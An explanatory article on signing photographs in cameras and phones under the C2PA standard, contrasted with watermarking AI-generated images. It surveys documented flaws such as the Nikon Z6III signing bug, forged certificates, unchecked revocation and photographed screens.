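# Signing real photographs in the camera instead of marking AI-generated images

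## How a camera signs a photograph and what the signature proves

Signed capture means that a camera attaches a cryptographic signature to a photograph or video when it takes it. Anyone who receives the file can use the signature to check who vouches for the device that signed it and whether the file has changed since. The common standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project with more than 300 members. The public name for the signed records is Content Credentials. The first camera on sale to use the standard was the Leica M11-P, released on 26 October 2023. Its launch announcement, Leica's *New* (2023), gives a US price of $9,195. Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added signing to some of their models.

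The other common response to AI-generated pictures is to mark the output of AI systems with a visible label, metadata in the file, or a watermark. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound, too faint for people to notice, that a matching detector can find. The C2PA standard supports both approaches, since an image generator can use the same format as a camera to sign a record stating that AI made the picture. C2PA's *FAQs* mention both people who want to spot AI content and people who want to know that a picture has stayed as the camera took it. The two approaches differ in which pictures carry the mark and who has to cooperate for the mark to be there.

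### From shutter to validator

Signing on the M11-P is optional. Once the photographer turns on "Leica Content Credentials" in the menu, the camera signs every picture.

The camera first computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the image's bytes. SHA-256, one of the three hash functions the standard allows, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives a completely different one, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

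The camera then builds a manifest, the record that will travel with the picture. It holds a set of statements, which the standard calls assertions. In the worked example in the C2PA specification, a camera's manifest contains details of the camera and its GPS position, a thumbnail, and the hash of the image. A further piece of data, the claim, lists these statements together with a hash of each. The camera signs the claim with its private key, a secret number that never needs to leave the device:

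signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(public key, claim, signature), which succeeds only if the private key signed exactly that claim. The signature is computed over a small piece of data, but it also covers the statements and the image, because the claim contains the hashes of the statements and one of the statements contains the hash of the image. The camera writes the result into the JPEG or raw file.

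A public key is only a number, so a certificate has to connect it to Leica. A certificate is a document, signed by its issuer, that ties a signing key to a named maker or device. D-Trust, a subsidiary of the German Federal Printing Office (Bundesdruckerei), issues Leica's certificates. According to *Content Credentials*, the printing office's own account of the project, each M11-P gets its own certificate during production, written to a security chip inside the camera.

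A validator is software that checks a manifest and reports the result to the user. It recomputes the hash of the image and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks that the certificate had not expired or been revoked (declared no longer trustworthy by its issuer). Finally, it traces the certificate to its issuer and looks for that issuer on a trust list, which contains the issuers the validator accepts. Since version 2.1, from September 2024, the C2PA standard has distinguished "valid" manifests from "trusted" ones. A manifest is "valid" if its signature and certificate dates pass the checks, and "trusted" only if the certificate also traces back to an issuer on the trust list.

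The time recorded with a photograph is less reliable than it looks. Sony warns that operators can change a camera's date and time, so its cameras can also record the time from a server. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service that signs the hash along with the current time. It proves that the file existed by then, but not how much earlier the picture was taken. Cameras in the field often have no connection and sign without a timestamp. C2PA (2025) explains that the manifest then stops being valid when the certificate expires, unless someone adds a timestamp before that date. Canon (2026) sells news organisations a system that handles certificates and trusted timestamps for pictures from its EOS R1 and R5 Mark II.

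### Changing, editing and copying a signed picture

If someone darkens one pixel of a signed M11-P photograph and saves the file with the old manifest, the validator computes a new hash, finds that it differs from the signed one, and reports that the picture no longer matches its manifest. The forger could write the new hash into the manifest, but that would invalidate the signature, and only the camera's private key can make a new one.

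Any change to the hashed data breaks the match, whether someone compresses the picture to load faster or paints out a person. The mismatch doesn't show which pixel changed or whether the change matters. Since version 2.2 (May 2025), however, the hash has been allowed to leave out a file's ordinary metadata sections, so a caption stored there, outside the manifest, can change without causing a mismatch.

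The standard lets photographers edit their signed pictures. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, gave an example in *Leica Launches World’s First Camera with Content Credentials*, published the day the M11-P came out. Someone opens an M11-P photograph in Photoshop, replaces the sky, exports the result and inspects it on Verify, a public website that reads Content Credentials. The exported file carries a second manifest with a hash of the new pixels, an entry for the edit and a pointer to the Leica manifest, which stays in the file as an "ingredient". The editing software signs the second manifest with its own key.

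A validator can compare only the newest manifest's hash with the edited picture, because the Leica hash belongs to an image with a different sky. The editing software checked the Leica record when it opened the file and noted the result. But C2PA concedes that without the original file, a later validator can confirm only that this earlier check took place. Anyone looking at the edited picture is therefore relying on the editing software as well as the camera, and a picture editor who wants to be sure should ask for the original.

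Anyone can remove the manifest by taking a screenshot, because the computer saves the displayed pixels in a new file without it. Social media platforms often remove it too when they resize pictures. The validator then finds no manifest, just as it finds none in an AI-generated image, a scanned print or a snapshot from most phones. A missing manifest therefore reveals very little about a picture, although the World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that viewers and software may still treat the picture as suspect.

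C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and use the picture to find it. One way is to use a watermark containing an identifier that leads to the record of a real photograph, rather than one that marks an image as AI-generated. The other is to use a fingerprint, an approximate description of the image that survives resizing. Fingerprint searches return near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

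### Why the trust list matters

In seconds, anyone can use free software to make a pair of keys and a certificate with any name on it, and the resulting signatures are mathematically as good as Leica's. A valid signature shows that the holder of some key signed the file, and anything more it proves depends on whose key it was.

In November 2023 a writer for Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, showed what happens if a validator neglects this. The writer made a certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG", copied the metadata from a genuine M11-P photograph, and used the Content Authenticity Initiative's free signing tool to attach a manifest to a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a 1990s toy. When the writer uploaded the file to Verify, the site listed a Leica as the camera and Leica Camera AG as the signer, and displayed Leica's red logo.

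The public key in the home-made certificate was different from Leica's, so comparing the two would have exposed the fake. Verify seems to have checked only for the word "Leica" in the certificate. The writer concluded that the system was easy to break. That is too harsh on the cryptography, since nobody had broken a hash or stolen a key, but it is fair to the product as the public used it, because most people relied on the website to validate photographs.

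Verify has since added a trust list. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the site now checks whether the signer's certificate, or one further up its chain, is on a list of known certificates. If it finds a match, it displays the certificate owner's name and the time of signing. Otherwise, it displays a message that it found no match. C2PA says one purpose of this interim list is to keep unknown signers from appearing valid on Verify. Under the present definitions, the Game Boy picture could at best be "valid", not "trusted".

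C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Its successor, the official C2PA Trust List, contains issuers that have accepted a published certificate policy and may give certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. After the freeze, the Content Authenticity Initiative still described Verify as using the interim list and said it would move to the official one "at some point".

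Validators can use different lists, and their results always depend on the list they use. IPTC, the standards body of the news industry, has a demonstration page that checks the same signed pictures against its own list of verified news publishers and against the Content Authenticity Initiative's temporary list. The results also identify products more than people. Quinn (2025) of IPTC notes that C2PA removed all references to personal and organisational identity from the core specification in version 2.0 (January 2024). A certificate can show that a Leica camera signed the picture, but the photographer's name may just be text that someone typed into a menu.

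### A chip in the camera or a certificate loaded later

All of this assumes that the private key stays private, and camera makers protect it in different ways. Leica built in dedicated hardware, for reasons that Nico Köhler, the company's head of product experience, gives in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Content Credentials arrives in the SL3-S camera, Leica’s most versatile full-frame system*. Leica's first version used only software and took nearly a minute to sign a picture. The engineers had to get that below a second and keep the key somewhere safe, so they chose a secure chip that holds the key and the certificate from the production line onwards.

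That choice left owners of older models without signing. Leica had shown signing on a demonstration M11 in October 2022, alongside a specially equipped Nikon Z 9 (Adobe, 2022). But the M11 sold in shops has no such chip, and no update can add one. When Leica issued firmware 2.0.1 for the M11, the M11 Monochrom and the M11-P, only the M11-P gained signing. Köhler also told The Phoblographer, a photography site, that delivering private keys through Leica's phone app would be feasible but could compromise security. He is defending his own product, but the worry is reasonable.

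Sony and Nikon instead load a certificate onto supported cameras after sale. Sony's *Digital Signature Function* (2024) describes the steps. The owner copies a licence file to a memory card and installs it, has the camera create a key pair for Sony's own signature, and then imports a separate C2PA certificate from a password-protected file. Sony provides a default C2PA certificate for free but says that it does not guarantee a valid C2PA signature. To get one, the owner needs a certificate that meets the requirements of a trust list.

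Nikon's version arrived on the Z6III with firmware 2.00 in August 2025. The owner applies for the service online and imports a certificate, issued by an outside vendor, over the network from Nikon Imaging Cloud. Nikon owners then have to manage the certificate, which Leica owners don't. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, tells owners to delete the certificate before they sell the camera, because the buyer could otherwise keep signing with it. If an owner revokes the certificate online, the camera still displays it as valid until the next time it connects. Within weeks of the release, a photographer found a flaw in the feature, and Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates already on cameras, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported.

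Makers can add signing to cameras people already own by loading certificates onto them, which matters if signed pictures are ever to be common. Leica's method works only for people who buy a new camera, but that camera has a protected place for the key from the factory.

### Provenance and authenticity

A signature is evidence about a photograph's provenance, which is the history of the file. It does not prove authenticity in the sense that the picture truthfully shows an event. Marketing sometimes blurs this difference. Bundesdruckerei writes that the truthfulness of image material "can be verified and ensured", which is more than any signature can do. C2PA disclaims any judgment on whether provenance data is "true". The word "authenticity" adds to the confusion, because the C2PA glossary defines it as a set of facts that one can cryptographically verify as free from tampering, and a picture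 can meet that definition and still mislead viewers.

If an M11-P photograph passes every check, and nobody has stolen the key or tricked the camera, the viewer knows that a real Leica recorded the pixels and that they are unchanged. But the photographer may have paid the people in the picture to weep, or left an empty square out of the frame so that thirty demonstrators look like a crowd of thousands. Someone can also share a genuine photograph of one flood years later as a picture of another, and the signed date would help only viewers who thought to check it.

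A signature also does not show whether the scene in front of the lens was itself a picture, because a camera signs a photograph of a screen in the same way as any other photograph. Sony accepts that a signature alone cannot confirm authenticity, and some of its cameras also record depth data so that a news organisation can check whether the subject was three-dimensional.

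## The argument for signing real pictures rather than marking synthetic ones

At the end of 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". By fingerprinting he evidently meant signing, because his next sentence, which Engadget's *Instagram chief* also quotes, suggests that camera makers could "cryptographically sign images at capture". He thought this would hold up better than marking fakes, but he still wanted AI labels. Elsewhere in the post, quoted in BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*, he wrote that Instagram needs to "label AI-generated content clearly" as well as work with manufacturers. Engadget read the post as Meta, Instagram's owner, handing its own problem to camera makers, and Meta does have an interest in doing that.

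*RealSeal* (Radharapu and Krishna, 2024) proposes a camera that judges how real a scene is and signs the judgment along with the picture. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) argues for a signing chip in every camera and microphone. The "watermarking" in its title refers to a cryptographic signature, not a signal hidden in the pixels. Neither paper reports a working device.

None of these people sets out the argument as a list of premises, but it needs roughly these five:

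1. Marks on AI output fail where they matter, because hostile users and open generators leave them out and other people can strip them.
2. Detecting AI pictures gets harder as generators improve.
3. Honest photographers want people to believe them, so they will cooperate.
4. Cameras can sign pictures reliably.
5. The signature reaches viewers, and they read it correctly.

If all five premises hold, signing real pictures should work better than marking synthetic ones. Premises 4 and 5 depend on how cameras, newsrooms and platforms have performed in practice, while the other three depend more on incentives and on what detectors can do.

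### Marks that go missing

A mark helps only if the generator adds it and nobody removes it. Leaving it out can be easy. To get unmarked pictures for an experiment in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) disabled the watermarking built into Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that anyone can download and run. They also cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

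Visible marks are easy to remove. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) points to tools for erasing the logo from Sora 2 videos, which spread across the web in October 2025. Hidden watermarks take more skill to remove, but the report also cites researchers who removed them almost perfectly with little damage to the image.

The European Union now requires marks by law. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Under Article 50(4), deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. For older systems, the law set a deadline of 2 December 2026, according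 to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Pictures that were circulating before 2 August need no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

The duty should raise the share of AI pictures that carry a mark, since large commercial services have a lot to lose if they ignore it. It will have much less effect on someone who runs a downloaded model at home with the watermark switched off. Kherraz makes a similar point about jurisdictions, arguing that a small country could attract AI companies by declining to require marks, as the Bahamas attracted cryptocurrency firms. Platforms also depend on the cooperation of AI companies and users. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Meta began by applying its "AI info" labels to content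 in which it found an industry-standard indicator or whose uploader disclosed using AI.

Still, a good watermark survives ordinary handling. Nemecek and colleagues compressed 500 marked pictures, cropped and resized them, and put them through a simulated screenshot, and their detector found the watermark in all 1,500 resulting files. So the premise holds for people who set out to deceive, but mostly not for others, including the many who pass on an AI picture without thinking about where it came from.

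Kherraz's best point is that removing a camera signature does less harm than removing an AI watermark. A fake can pass as real once its watermark is gone, but removing the signature from a real photograph only removes the proof that it is real and doesn't make any fake more convincing. This assumes that viewers don't treat unsigned pictures as fake, and Kherraz writes that unsigned content may or may not be authentic.

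### Detectors against better generators

Mosseri expects platforms to identify AI content well at first and then to lose ground as generators become more realistic. Some mathematics supports this. Let *d* be the total variation distance between real and generated pictures, meaning the largest gap, over all possible sets of pictures, between the probability that a real picture falls in the set and the probability that a generated one does. A detector amounts to a choice of one such set, namely the pictures it flags. So for any detector at all:

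share of fakes it flags − share of real pictures it flags ≤ *d*

If generators improve until *d* is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real photographs can catch at most 11% of the fakes. Kherraz takes this reasoning from research on AI text and thinks AI pictures will also become harder to tell from real ones, because developers train generators to match the distribution of real data as closely as they can.

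Nobody knows *d* for today's image generators, and a picture that fools people may still contain statistical traces that software can find. The bound also does little to limit the detection of watermarks, which are designed to keep *d* large. A watermarked picture looks real to a person but differs from real pictures in a way that a matching detector can read, and greater realism does not make the watermark harder to detect. Mosseri's prediction is therefore plausible for unmarked AI pictures but has little bearing on marked ones.

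Signing doesn't get rid of detection either. In RealSeal, the device records depth, sound, motion and temperature along with the image. A machine-learning model scores how consistent these are with a real event, and the device signs the image together with the score. A picture of a screen showing a politician's speech should score low because the screen is flat and has the wrong heat pattern. But the scoring model is a detector, and it has to stay ahead of people trying to fool it, though it has far more data than a platform that receives only a JPEG. Radharapu and Krishna concede that a body double or a mask could still get a high score.

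### Who would cooperate

The most attractive part of the argument is that signing requires cooperation only from people who want to be believed, whereas marking requires it from people who make fakes. Kherraz extends this argument to camera makers, who will need something else to sell as AI makes it easier to get a beautiful picture without a good camera. They can offer provable authenticity, which a generator cannot. Regulators would also have fewer companies to supervise, because hardware manufacturing is concentrated in a few firms and places.

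Kherraz cites Blu-ray as a precedent. Its licensing body gives decryption keys to manufacturers that follow its security rules and can shut out a player whose key has leaked. But cameras work differently from disc players, which makes the precedent less close.

Player manufacturers had to join because a player without a licence cannot play the film. But a camera still takes the same photograph without a signing chip, so a maker that leaves the chip out loses only the customers who care about signatures.

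Some honest photographers also have good reason to refuse to sign their pictures. If every camera has its own key, someone could collect the online pictures signed with one key and work out who took them, which could endanger a journalist whom a government is looking for. Kherraz considers giving many devices the same key, but then one stolen key would discredit the pictures from all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys and have it pick one at random for each picture. That makes pictures harder to link, though two signed with the same key would still come from the same camera.

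Many other people want their pictures to be believed and would sign them if they had a camera that could. Young and colleagues mention citizens who record human rights abuses without access to provenance tools.

### What a missing signature tells the viewer

The main objection is that as long as almost no real photographs are signed, anyone can delete the record from an AI picture and end up with a file that looks like every other photograph. The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes this argument in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, a blog post from the summer of 2026. He likes the design of C2PA but thinks it is not useful yet.

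By his figures, FotoForensics, a website that analyses pictures people upload, sees about a dozen files with C2PA records a week, or roughly 600 of the 900,000 it processes in a year, and nearly all of those come from AI generators. The site's visitors are not a random sample, but the number would have to be off by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Goedecke adds that Google's Pixel 10 was the only phone signing photographs by default when he wrote.

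The more real pictures are signed, the more strongly a missing signature suggests a fake. Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 900 are real, 100 are fake, and none of the fakes are signed. Before checking for a signature, a viewer should give any picture a 90% chance of being real. If 5% of the real pictures are signed, 855 of the 955 unsigned pictures are real, so an unsigned picture still has about a 90% chance of being real. If 95% are signed, only 45 of the 145 unsigned pictures are real, and the chance drops to about 31%.

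Fakes may obtain signatures too, for instance if someone photographs a screen. Let *s* be the share of real pictures with a signature and *f* the share of fakes with one. The odds that a picture is real start at 9 to 1, and Bayes' rule gives:

odds if signed = 9 × *s* / *f*

odds if unsigned = 9 × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

| Real pictures with a signature | Fakes with a signature | Chance that a signed picture is real | Chance that an unsigned picture is real |
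|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| 95% | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 5% | 99% | 32% |

If 5% of real pictures and 5% of fakes are signed, a signature doesn't help the viewer tell them apart. Even if half of all real pictures are signed and no fakes are, an unsigned picture is probably real.

Goedecke's objection is therefore a strong reason not to infer anything from a missing signature, but a much weaker reason not to rely on one that is present. If 5% of real pictures and 0.1% of fakes have signatures, a signed picture is real with probability 99.8%. A newspaper can therefore use signatures to check its own photographers' pictures before signing is widely adopted. But *f* must stay far below *s*, which leaves little room for forged signatures when adoption is low.

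High adoption would create a different problem, because the better signing exposes fakes, the more it harms honest people who can't or won't sign. In the 95% case, 45 real pictures are left among the unsigned ones, which viewers have good reason to distrust. Some would come from old phones, and some from whistleblowers, whom Goedecke expects to strip the record for their own safety. Radharapu and Krishna want people to treat unmarked content sceptically. Young and colleagues expect such scepticism to grow as signatures become common, and worry that it will discredit legitimate pictures.

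Goedecke argues that signing will succeed only if every camera and phone does it by default and social media companies stop stripping the records. He thinks this will take years and probably more regulation. As of January 2026, California law moved toward the first condition but did not require signing by default. According to Young and colleagues, it required manufacturers of recording devices produced for sale there from 2028 to give users the option to include provenance data.

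### Using signatures and marks together

Goedecke also overstates his case when he calls it useless to tag AI images alone. Suppose that, in the same invented set of 1,000 pictures, generators mark 80 of the 100 fakes, nobody removes the marks and no camera signs anything. An unmarked picture is then real with probability 900/920, or about 98%. Marking most of the fakes helps the ordinary viewer more than signing 5% of the real pictures. But the 20 unmarked fakes would include most of those made to deceive, and a signature on a real picture is more useful in disputes about deception.

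Young and colleagues favour combining the methods. Microsoft helped found C2PA and also sells generative AI, so it has a stake in both. Their report calls "certifying reality itself" a priority, but it also recommends that AI services attach both a signed manifest and a watermark to their output. They worked through 60 combinations of results from checking a picture's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and a watermark alone was never enough. In all 20, either the file had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash.

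This analysis assumes that a picture was generated and signed in a secure data centre, which fits an AI service much better than a camera. Young and colleagues say that high confidence is not feasible for conventional offline cameras without secure hardware in the device. They also expect that most files will, for now, get no result from any of the three checks.

Microsoft also warns about "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. In one scenario, an attacker uses an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a genuine photograph, and the tool truthfully records that AI modified the picture. A crude validator then reads the watermark and reports the whole photograph as AI-generated. Microsoft proposes showing viewers the original thumbnail and the region that changed. In another scenario, the attacker strips the marks from an AI image and signs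 it with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera took it. A validator can catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Microsoft did not test these worked examples on viewers.

In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image's signed manifest can contradict its watermark. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, gave each a hidden 256-bit watermark, and signed copies with two different manifests. One recorded that AI had created the image. The other listed only an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for the image's origin, which they say the C2PA standard permits. All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the cryptographic check, even though their watermarks identified them as AI output.

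The Verify website reported the image as AI-generated when given the accurate manifest and as human-edited when given the other. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. In C2PA's terms, the manifests were "valid" but not "trusted". Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning, but they did not test one.

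Their solution is to compare the two signals. A picture fails if it has a valid manifest that does not disclose AI but the detector recovers more than 75% of the expected watermark bits (guessing would get about half). They tested this check on 3,500 files, made up of four basic versions of each of the 500 images and three more versions with the misleading manifest, one compressed, one cropped and one put through the simulated screenshot. The check caught all 2,000 contradictions and raised no false alarms among the other 1,500 files.

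The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers inserted the watermark themselves, chose an unusually robust one, and tested no camera photographs. A weaker watermark could be lost, which would remove the contradiction and leave only the misleading manifest.

A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is wrong. Kherraz cites research in which attackers made detectors find AI watermarks in real images. Adding such a watermark changes the pixels, so the camera's signature would no longer match. But if the attacker then signed the altered copy with an editing tool and disclosed no AI, the joint check would flag a real photograph as a fake. The photographer's best answer would be to produce the original file with the camera's signature intact, but that would settle the matter only if people had good reason to trust the signature.

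## Can a camera's signature be trusted?

Canon and Nikon both sold systems for verifying photographs in the 2000s, and the Russian software company ElcomSoft broke both. It announced in November 2010 that it had extracted the secret keys from Canon cameras, and in April 2011 it announced the same for Nikon. With the keys it could sign altered pictures, and the makers' verification software accepted them as genuine. Secure chips have since made keys much harder to extract, but someone broke Nikon's next system in 2025 without needing the key.

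### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon launched the Z6III's signing feature on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and professional creators. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack described a way around it in *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, published on Nikon Rumors.

The flaw was in the multiple-exposure function, which blends two or more pictures into one. The Z6III lets the photographer pick a raw file already on the memory card as the first picture. It accepted any valid Z6III file, including one from another Z6III, and signed the blended JPEG as if the signing camera had captured everything in it. In Horshack's first test, his camera put Content Credentials on a picture taken by a second Z6III that had no certificate. The picture showed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack".

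When it announced the firmware, Nikon (2025) noted that the camera adds no provenance information to pictures edited in the camera. Blending in an old file is much like such an edit, but the camera evidently treated it as ordinary shooting. Horshack stressed that he had not broken the cryptography. The key was still secret, and the camera used it to sign whatever its software supplied.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Within weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger plane, PetaPixel reported. His first test had involved photographing a graphic, but this was an exact digital copy of an AI image. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack attributed the pug's purple tint, a possible sign of the fake, to his own rudimentary colour conversion, which he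 had not had time to improve.

The suspension kept new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which removed the certificate. Shortly before 22 September, Nikon emailed registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate it had loaded onto cameras since the launch. It also told them that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer proved anything.

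Honest early customers therefore lost their proof along with everyone else. Nikon had little choice, because the flaw had existed from the start and a validator could not tell forged pictures from genuine ones. The company had still not restored the service by 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

### Revoked certificates that still pass

Revoking a certificate has no effect unless validators check whether it has been revoked. C2PA's software kit included code for this check, but PetaPixel reported that it was off by default in the available validators. When Horshack forced the check, his forged pictures failed. Nikon could not fix this alone, because it controls the certificates but not the websites and programs that read them. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could, and he asked the developers of c2patool, a free validator, to turn the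 check on by default.

The problem persisted after the news coverage. In April 2026, researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of C2PA (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). They tested two validators on an AI image that Horshack's Z6III had signed. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, although Horshack's pictures were already failing forced checks in September.

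The C2PA standard makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, out of concern for privacy. A validator that does check has to query an online service about the certificate, which can reveal that someone is looking at a picture signed with it. The standard forbids the alternative, a downloadable list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues think such a list would protect privacy better. A device that has downloaded the list can look up a certificate without revealing which one.

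They also found that someone can replace a picture's trusted timestamp, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. When they altered the timestamp on a signed picture, validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest timestamp service certifies only the present time, so a replacement from one would be later than the original and could make an old picture look recent.

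The recorded location has a similar weakness. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the GPS position in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. The researchers changed the position in a signed photograph, and ProofMode's validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

Other pictures wrongly fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Some signed media became unverifiable within months, partly because certificates had expired, but US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

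C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies cameras and validators, does not reliably catch such problems. It relies largely on what makers report about their own products and does not examine source code. That helps explain how two certified validators can disagree about the same picture.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of its security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The first conclusion is rather sweeping, since none of their four illustrated examples changes the pixels of a genuine photograph while keeping its signature valid. A picture editor can avoid many of these problems by turning on revocation checks and asking the photographer when and where the picture was taken. A reader who pastes a picture into a public website can't do the same, and has no reason to suspect that the revocation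 check is off.

C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its standard, from January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the researchers' remaining concerns.

### Photographing a screen

None of these repairs would stop someone from photographing a fake on a screen or in print, which doesn't require a bug or tampering with the camera.

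Sony's depth data, which news organisations check through the company's Camera Verify service, is meant to show when someone has photographed a monitor instead of a real scene. In a normal portrait the nose is closer to the camera than the ears, but on a monitor everything lies in one plane. The check should be less useful when the real subject is also flat, such as a document or poster, or so far away that depth hardly varies.

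### Phones and the software around the key

An attacker who wants a better result than a photographed screen can attack the device's software. The Pixel 10 has strong protection for its key but is still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains Google's design. The phone creates its signing keys inside a security chip, the Titan M2, and keeps them there. Before Google issues a certificate, the phone has to prove that it is genuine hardware, that it started up with an approved version of Android, and that the request comes from the real camera app. The app reached Assurance Level 2, then the highest security rating in C2PA's programme.

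The chip prevents theft of the key, but an attacker who controls the operating system may still be able to get the chip to sign a fake picture. Lynch and Hanna say that security depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security patches.

In August 2026 a security researcher used a software exploit to take control of a Google phone and produce signed fakes. The researcher needed the exploit because simply unlocking the phone should make it fail Google's start-up check. Defenders of signing replied that very few people would go to such lengths, and that many don't even bother to remove a visible watermark from an AI picture. That is true of casual fakes, but somebody with one compromised phone could set up a website that signs any picture uploaded to it, and its users wouldn't need any skill.

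Google's protection of photographers' privacy could make such an attack harder to recover from. Each Pixel key signs only one picture, which goes further than Kherraz's proposal to pick from a set of keys, and Google says that even it cannot link a user's pictures to one another. If so, Google presumably could not find and revoke all the pictures that a compromised phone had signed.

### Signing in the sensor

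In most signing cameras, the sensor sends the image to a processor, which signs it. An attacker with access to the connection between them could replace the real image with a synthetic one, which the processor would then sign. Fast Company judged this hard but possible, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos*.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a sensor chip that closes this gap by signing data at the moment of capture. The signature can go into a public register, such as a blockchain, where anyone can compare it with the original data. Fernando Cardes, one of the developers, says that a forger would have to attack the chip physically, which would make mass production of fakes practically impossible. The chip is not foolproof, since it would also sign a photo of a screen showing a fake image. The design also needs new sensors, whereas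 makers can add C2PA signing to some existing cameras with a firmware update.

Another difficulty with signing the sensor's data is that the signature does not match the finished photograph. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and software has to fill in the other two (demosaicing), adjust the brightness and compress the result. Each of these steps changes the data, so someone has to vouch for the processing as well.

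### Apple Reference Image

Apple's answer is to do the processing on its own servers. Apple (2026) described the system, Apple Reference Image, on 15 September 2026. It works with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only if the photographer has turned on a special mode. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, told Axios (*Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, 2026) that adoption would take time because of these limits, but he called Apple's entry into the field significant.

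Each sensor creates its own key on the factory line and never releases the private half. In reference mode, the camera restarts so that the sensor's firmware cannot modify the pixels, and the sensor signs them before they reach the rest of the phone. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the signed package a digital negative. Someone who took over the operating system, as in the August demonstration, would receive pixels that were already signed and could not change them without invalidating the signature.

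Apple also replaces the single timestamp with two. The phone regularly collects a signed time token from Apple's server, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one. When the photographer takes a picture, that token goes into the signed data. The phone then requests a second token. If *t* is the time of capture:

time of the last token before the picture ≤ *t* ≤ time of the token after it

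Suppose the phone collects a token at 14:00, takes a picture at 14:10 and gets the second token at 14:11. The picture must have been taken between 14:00 and 14:11, because the first token did not exist before 14:00 and the second shows that the picture existed by 14:11. An ordinary trusted timestamp gives only the upper limit. The lower limit stops someone from presenting a photo of last year's flood as today's.

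A phone that has been offline for two days still produces a valid interval, but a much wider one. Google's Pixel 10 gives a more precise time in that situation. It keeps a protected clock, separate from the one the user can change, and signs timestamps offline as long as the phone stays on. The viewer then has to trust the phone's clock instead of Apple's server.

To get a picture that other people can verify, the user "develops" the negative by uploading it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing data that even Apple cannot see. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together. They then do the minimum processing, and Apple's signing service signs the result. Outside experts can inspect the software that does this, according to Apple's post as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Apple Reference Image*.

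Every finished reference image carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot use it to tell which phone took a picture or whether two pictures came from the same phone. Schneier (2026) writes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can verify that several images came from one iPhone, but according to Apple's description, an outside observer cannot. This protection begins only when the photo is developed. A commenter on Schneier's post quotes Apple's warning that a reference photo shared before development may reveal the phone's serial number and the parts of the scene that the zoom cut off.

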